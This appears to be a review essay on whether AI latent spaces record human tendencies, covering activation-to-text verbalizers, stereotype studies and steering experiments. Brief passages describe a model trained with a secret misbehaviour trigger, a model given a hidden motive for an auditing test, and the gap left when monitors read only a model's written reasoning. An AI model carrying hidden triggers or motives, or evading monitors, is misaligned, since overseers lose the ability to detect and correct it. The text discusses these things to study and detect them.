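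The descriptions nevertheless contain many false details. One attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain them. Another mentioned a particular Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records but did not name that one. The loss helps to explain such errors, because a false detail like the chronicle's name can improve the reconstruction if it leads the reconstructor to the right subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing false but relevant claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing irrelevant ones, though less than removing true ones. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the explained variance rose.

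The researchers found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They could check only claims about the input text, because there is no visible text to compare with a claim about what the model was inferring. Claims of that kind need evidence from another method.

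Editing a description can provide such evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the descriptions mentioned rabbits before the model began the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed both versions and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. The edit succeeded about half the time, with endings such as "a ferocious mouse".

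### What a bottleneck of words can lose

A text of fewer than 500 tokens cannot record everything in a vector with thousands of entries, and training with this loss favours describing whatever accounts for the most variance. The researchers scale every activation to length one. If a feature contributes 0.25 to the squared length but appears in only one text in 10,000, leaving it out of the descriptions raises the average error by 0.25 / 10,000, or 0.000025. A verbalizer could therefore score very well without mentioning a rare human tendency.

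Some information may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model trained to misbehave when it encounters a secret trigger. The model may be unable to describe the trigger, although methods that examine the activations directly can detect it. They do not know how often this happens. The early training also biases the verbalizer toward writing about the kinds of things that another language model selected as important in a text.

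But much of the unexplained 20–40% could come from imprecise descriptions rather than from concepts that have no words. Suppose a model stores the time of year as an angle on a circle of radius one, and the description is "early spring". If the reconstructor's date is 20 degrees off, the squared error is 2 − 2cos 20°, or about 0.12. Points spread evenly around the circle have a variance of 1, so 12% of the variance remains unexplained even though "early spring" was the right concept.

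A researcher could test whether the remainder contains a human tendency by subtracting the reconstruction from the activation and using the result to predict people's behaviour. If it predicted new cases better than the descriptions alone, the descriptions must have missed something relevant. She could then find pairs of texts that differ in this remainder and ask independent people to describe the difference, as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with faces. If people disagreed on the description, that would not prove that the pattern had no name, because it might combine several ordinary things.

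### How far researchers trust the translations

So far, researchers have mainly used the translations to investigate models rather than people. In one test, they trained a model to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic reports that an automated investigator with the translations, but without access to the training data, found the motive in 12–15% of attempts. Investigators without the translations succeeded less than 3% of the time. Anthropic advises reading the translations for their themes and confirming any findings by independent methods.

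In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of a network's mechanisms, but over the past year has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so anyone who monitors only what a model writes may miss more of its problems. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly, as the translations do.

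## What a match with human data shows

Most of the evidence that latent spaces record human tendencies comes from matches, in which angles, projections or predictions from a network correlate with human data such as survey ratings, census figures or judges' decisions. Such a correlation can have several causes, and a researcher who mistakes one for another will draw the wrong conclusion about people.

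### Four explanations for one correlation

Suppose that in a language model the direction from "morning person" to "night person" has a clearly positive cosine with the direction from "conventional" to "creative", and that survey respondents also rate night people as more creative. This match could have several explanations. Night people may really do more creative work, or people may only believe that they do. Writers may like to portray poets working late at night, whatever they believe about when poets work. Or the result may depend on the researcher's choice of words, appearing when "poet" and "jazz" define the creative end of the axis but not when "potter" and "gardening" do.

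| What the match may reflect | A test |
|---|---|
| how people behave | Hold people's beliefs about the behaviour constant, and check whether the network's pattern still predicts records of it. |
| what people believe about one another | Find cases where beliefs about a group are wrong, and check whether the network agrees with the beliefs or with the facts. |
| conventions of writing | Train the same kind of network on letters, news and novels from one place and period, and check whether the pattern changes. |
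| the researcher's choice of words or prompts | Write many reasonable word lists or prompts in advance, and count how often the result holds. |

More than one explanation can be true, as with the word vectors for occupations, which reflected both employment and stereotypes.

A model's answers may also match people's on average but depend on different things. *Overstating attitudes, ignoring networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) compared simulated survey answers about susceptibility to misinformation with human ones. The simulated answers depended too heavily on respondents' attitudes and habits, and hardly at all on their personal networks. A test for behaviour therefore has to compare both the answers and what they depend on.

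The literary scholar Ted Underwood gives an example of a writing convention that shaped a latent space (*Mapping the latent spaces of culture*, 2021). CLIP, a network that places pictures and captions in one space, associates the phrase "Unreal Engine" with a consistent, cartoonish style. Unreal Engine is software for making games, and the association comes from people often naming it in the captions of pictures made with it, not from the dictionary meaning of "unreal".

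The researcher's choices can matter more than any of this. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop drawing scientific claims from LLM social simulations without robustness audits*, found that one change to a simulation's design shifted a result by 76 percentage points in one leading model and by 1 point in another. They conclude that researchers have to measure robustness separately for every claim and every model. It makes sense to do this before the other tests, since researchers don't need to look for a further explanation if a result depends on one phrase.

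### Models of culture

Some scholars want to study the beliefs and conventions that a psychologist looking for behaviour would have to filter out. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, argues that language models have no access to meaning because meaning is what one individual intends to convey to another. Underwood replies that historians constantly find meaning in things that no single author intended, such as genres, nursery rhymes and folktale motifs. On this view, a language model represents collective practices rather than an individual mind, and its biases are part of what a historian wants to study. He proposes training several models on different publications or periods and comparing them, since few people expect one correctly balanced account of the past.

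*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have accumulated. A market price, for example, compresses the knowledge and wishes of thousands of buyers and sellers into one number, and loses most of the detail. If the price of wheat rises, a baker doesn't need to know whether the cause is a drought or a new taste for bread. A psychologist studying a latent space does want to know what caused the patterns in it, so the lost detail matters more to her.

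Farrell and colleagues also argue from this comparison that large models will be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data, and least accurate about rare or new ones. They think the models could also help people find patterns in culture that no individual can see. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, add that it is a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The argument about summaries does not depend on this claim, because an agent could also have learned about people from a summary.

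In *Computational Structuralism* (2026), Kozlowski draws the more ambitious conclusion that relations among words must be enough to model discourse, because language models produce fitting text without access to the things that words refer to or to the people who use them. If he is right, a match with what people say is not evidence that a network has captured anything about those people beyond their discourse.

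### Whose culture is it?

Nelson and Einhorn agree that language records culture, but object that the newest models no longer capture any particular culture. When sociologists trained word vectors on narratives from the nineteenth-century American South, they knew whose associations they were measuring. A large language model is trained on text from many languages, centuries and communities at once. No person could have read that much text or lived in all the social positions it was written from.

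Suppose wine has an association of 0.8 with celebration in one community and −0.8 in another, which considers it sinful. If the first community wrote 90% of the text, averaging over all the text would give 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is somewhat too low for the first community and has the wrong sign for the second.

A language model can do better than an average because it adjusts its predictions to whoever seems to be writing. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) argues that a single model can therefore contain many discourses, and that the right prompt brings out one of them. Nelson and Einhorn are less optimistic, citing a series of evaluations in which simulated respondents gave a narrower range of answers than real populations do, even when researchers assigned them a demographic group or an individual persona.

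They also suggest that the problem may grow as models improve, because networks may be converging on one representation of the world. This part of the objection is weaker, because the re-tests of convergence found that networks agree much less on distances than on which items are neighbours. Even if all networks had the same space, it could still represent that different communities see wine differently.

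Nelson and Einhorn consider two remedies, the first of which is to steer a model towards a social perspective. When they steered a Gemma model with a feature for cats, it gave coherent answers focused on cats at a strength of 192 but incoherent ones at 300. A perspective is much harder to isolate than cats, because the outlook of a suffragist or a factory worker is a system of meanings and experiences. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) proposes steering vectors for the race, gender or conservatism of simulated people, but cites studies that found limited usefulness and harmful side effects. Even if the steering works, a vector for "old" could make a model write the way people imagine old people think, which may differ from how they actually think.

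The other remedy is to train a model only on texts from a known period or community. Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, learned from texts up to 1930, and TypewriterLM from texts up to 1913. But a cut-off date does not produce a single standpoint, because people in 1930 disagreed and some published far more than others. In Nelson and Einhorn's informal trials, Talkie's language and assumptions often seemed to come from the late nineteenth or early twentieth century rather than from 1930. This is unsurprising, since its training texts also include older ones.

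Both remedies are hard to check. A historian will notice if a model simulating 1914 mentions a building from 1928 or uses the term "African-American", but it is much harder to notice when a model has the right facts and reasons about them with today's moral assumptions. Researchers want these models because they cannot directly observe how people in the past thought, which also leaves them little to compare the results with. A partial check would be to hold back some abolitionists' letters, for instance, and test whether a model trained on other abolitionist texts predicts them better than a general model of the period does. If it did not, there would be no grounds for saying that it represents their standpoint.

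### What people and models see in inkblots

*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) separates what people in a group think from what others believe they think. The study used four Rorschach inkblots and eight works of abstract art, which have no established meaning that a model could have read about. 300 people each looked at four of the images and named three objects, three concepts and a feeling that came to mind. Other participants then guessed what members of two opposed groups would name. The study used five pairs of groups, including Republicans and Democrats, and morning people and night people, with 300 participants for each pair.

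Two models that accept images, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, did both tasks. For the first task, they received a persona, such as "You are a Republican". The same two models then judged which of the two groups each set of words came from. The table shows the percentage of sets that GPT-4o mini judged correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Source of the words | Politics | Gender | Extrovert or introvert | City or country | Morning or night |
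|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people's own associations | 49.3 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| people's guesses about groups | 65.0 | 74.8 | 77.1 | 74.9 | 78.2 |
| Llama's guesses about groups | 79.3 | 90.4 | 97.2 | 95.0 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o mini's guesses about groups | 90.4 | 84.9 | 99.9 | 95.4 | 97.0 |

Across both judges, accuracy was 46–60% for people's own associations, 57–79% for people's guesses and 71–99.9% for the models' guesses. When the models answered in a persona, the judges were right only 51–73% of the time for four of the pairs, but 77–84% of the time for extroverts and introverts. The models' extrovert and introvert personas therefore differed far more than real extroverts and introverts do.

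The models' answers were also less varied than people's. Zhao and colleagues measured variety by Shannon entropy, where p is the share of answers that consist of a particular word:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 2 bits when four words are equally common, but only 0.24 bits when one of them makes up 97% of the answers and the others 1% each. People's answers had higher entropy than the models' for all five pairs, even when the researchers set the models to produce their most random output.

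Zhao and colleagues conclude that people exaggerate stereotypes while models hallucinate them. When they mapped the answers with sentence embeddings, people's guesses about groups lay close to people's own associations. The models' guesses, especially those of GPT-4o mini, fell in quite different regions from the answers the models gave when assigned a persona. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures, because the map has only two dimensions.

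The accuracy figures also need careful interpretation, because a judge that relies on stereotypes can detect only differences that match them. If country people really saw more masks and city people more birds, a judge with the opposite stereotype would score below 50%. But Zhao and colleagues also compared people's answers with one another, without a judge, and again found little difference between groups.

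A more serious problem is that the human guesses came from hundreds of people, while each model answered the same prompt 80 times. Suppose three quarters of people are sure that men see machines and women see flowers, and the rest are equally sure of the reverse. Each person has a perfectly sharp stereotype, but a judge that shares the majority's view will be right only 75% of the time. So the models' stereotypes may be no sharper than a typical person's, just more consistent than a crowd's. The researchers had also falsely told participants that research had found differences between the groups, which may have made the guesses more stereotyped than usual.

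Zhao and colleagues tried to make up for the lack of individual data. They say in their abstract that the models continued to hallucinate stereotypes even after fine-tuning on participants' responses, but they describe a narrower procedure that used prompts instead of further training. They gave GPT-4o mini a participant's real answers to three images and had it predict that person's answers to a fourth. The predictions hardly differed between groups, which is correct, but they were still much more alike than people's answers, so the individual data did not restore people's variety. The experiment does not show whether such data would remove the exaggerated guesses about groups, because the researchers did not ask the model for any.

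The study is still good evidence that these models assume differences where there are almost none. The judges did much better than chance on people's guesses about groups, so the models and the participants must share some stereotypes. Of the four explanations of a match, the one about beliefs fits this result best. However, both models are small and date from 2024, and the study examined only their outputs. A latent space can contain information that the output does not use. This was the case for the models that distinguished a wish for recognition from a wish for criticism internally but did not use the difference in their responses. Probes on the activations for an inkblot might find something closer to people's own associations.

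### A pandemic the model had not read about

In another case, a language model correctly predicted how groups would differ over an event that happened after its training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from text published up to October 2019, just before COVID-19 appeared. Kozlowski and colleagues used it to examine whether the American partisan divide over the pandemic was already implicit in political discourse, or whether party leaders created it. The answer was not obvious beforehand, because psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of death and aversion to contamination, and Republicans had been more worried than Democrats about Ebola in 2014.

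Each prompt first described the speaker as either a lifelong Republican who had voted for Donald Trump or a lifelong Democrat who had voted for Hillary Clinton. It then mentioned a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus, named one of 49 controversies, such as mask mandates, and ended with words like "I believe this is a". Variations in wording brought the number of questions to 179, and the researchers collected 500 completions per question for each party, or 179,000 in total. They embedded each answer and calculated its cosine similarity to "good idea" minus its cosine similarity to "bad idea", or used a similar pair of phrases. They counted a prediction as correct if the gap between the parties had the same direction as in surveys during the pandemic.

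The direction was correct in 84% of cases. Simulated liberals were more willing to be vaccinated and more favourable to mask mandates and lockdowns, while simulated conservatives preferred to leave vaccines and masks to personal choice. But the simulated conservatives were also more supportive of requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in bars, and more afraid of the virus. Changing the first words of the answer could also reverse a result. Simulated conservatives were more in favour of keeping businesses open than simulated liberals when the answer began with "I think", but less in favour when it began with "I believe that".

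Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's wrong predictions may show how the pandemic could have polarised Americans differently, though they acknowledge that the predictions may simply be errors. When GPT-3 had to justify its answers, its conservative reasons for fearing the virus often described it as a foreign weapon, and its liberal reasons for not being afraid often expressed trust in the government and scientists to deal with it. But if correct predictions are taken to confirm the method and wrong ones to show that history could have gone differently, no result can count against the method.

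Chance is also a low standard here, because following a simple rule, that liberals favour government protection and conservatives favour personal choice, would give the right answer to most of the questions. As Kozlowski and colleagues note, opinion on gun control, healthcare and motorcycle helmets already followed this pattern, and many of the 49 issues are variations on a few policies. GPT-3 may have done little more than extend this pattern to a new case. That is still a finding about American politics, and the theories about fear and contamination would have led to the wrong prediction.

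The result is compatible with the inkblot findings, since a model that always predicts large differences between groups will be right only when the groups do differ along familiar lines. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that predictions succeed where an issue already has a settled cultural meaning for each group. The COVID-19 study could not have detected exaggeration because it scored only the direction of each gap, so a model that predicted a huge gap would count as correct even if the real one was tiny. The match is also with the attitudes and intentions people stated in surveys, not with whether they actually wore masks.

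### Does a latent variable cause the scores?

Even a match with behaviour would leave open what kind of thing the network has found. Psychologists face the same question about their own latent variables. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, contrast two kinds of model. In a reflective model, the latent variable causes the scores, as general intelligence does in Spearman's equation. Dominant people agree that they would make good military leaders because they are dominant. In a formative model, the latent variable summarises the scores:

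status = w₁ · income + w₂ · education + w₃ · neighbourhood + e

A pay rise improves someone's socioeconomic status, but a rise in status does not cause the pay rise.

Borsboom and colleagues argue that anyone who uses a reflective model must assume that the latent variable exists independently of the test. The theory of such models is largely about error, such as the chance that John scores higher than Jane although she is more intelligent. Such an error is possible only if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent.

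A good fit does not show that the variable exists, though. If each person tosses ten coins and heads count as correct answers, about 5% of people will get eight or more right. The results will perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard model for ability tests, even though no one is better at tossing heads than anyone else. The form of the variable can be just as uncertain. A model with five continuous factors and one with six types of people imply the same correlations, so correlations alone cannot show whether personality has five dimensions or six types.

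The axes that researchers find in latent spaces are often summaries in this sense. Borsboom (2006) points out that principal components are computed from the scores and therefore cannot cause them. This applies to the warmth and competence axes in Qwen and the valence axis in Claude. If such an axis resembles a psychological factor, the two bodies of data have a similar overall pattern, but the resemblance does not show that a single underlying cause produced the pattern in either.

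Causes of differences between people may also fail to operate within a person. Practised typists are faster than beginners and make fewer mistakes, but any typist who hurries makes more mistakes. Borsboom and colleagues accept that differences in intelligence may cause differences in test scores across a population. They deny that this shows Einstein's intelligence caused his own scores, since a model can fit a population without fitting most of its members. Weinberger later objected that a latent variable must act within people to be a cause at all. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits the objection with spelling out the strong assumptions behind these models.

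Anyone can test the effect of height by giving a person platform shoes and seeing that they reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person would. Psychologists have no equivalent way to raise a person's intelligence or altruism and observe the effect.

### What steering can and cannot add

Steering a network along a direction can test whether that direction acts as a latent variable. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a steering vector from the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much money to give to another, who has no say, and then applies it to other games. In the Trust Game, an investor can send money to a partner and hope to get some back. The model normally invested 16.4% of its money. Steering towards altruism raised this to 43.2%, and steering the other way lowered it to 2.8%. Contributions to a common fund also rose and fell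 with the direction of steering. One direction in this model therefore influences several kinds of choice, as a latent variable should in a reflective model.

This does not show that a single trait has the same effects in people. Suppose people give money in the Dictator Game because they would feel guilty otherwise, and invest in the Trust Game because they are optimistic about others. Writers might still describe both acts as kind, and a network that learned from their descriptions could represent both with one direction. Steering along that direction would change both choices together, even though guilt and optimism vary separately in people.

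The same difficulty affects the wording of a model's answers. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering a model towards altruism in the Dictator Game raised its use of "kind" to about 1.1 times per answer, up from 0.02 without steering. Steering in the opposite direction raised its use of "utility" from 0.2 to 1.5 times per answer. The study compares this with evidence that stable traits shape both people's choices and the reasons they give. But a model could have learned the connection from novels in which generous characters talk about kindness and selfish ones calculate, so the result is equally consistent with a writing convention and with human psychology.

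To find out whether altruism works this way in people, researchers would have to observe the same people playing both games many times and check whether their giving and investing rise and fall together. They could also try to change one person's sense of guilt and see whether only that person's giving changes. The steering result can help researchers choose which games to compare, but they need data from human players to draw conclusions about people.
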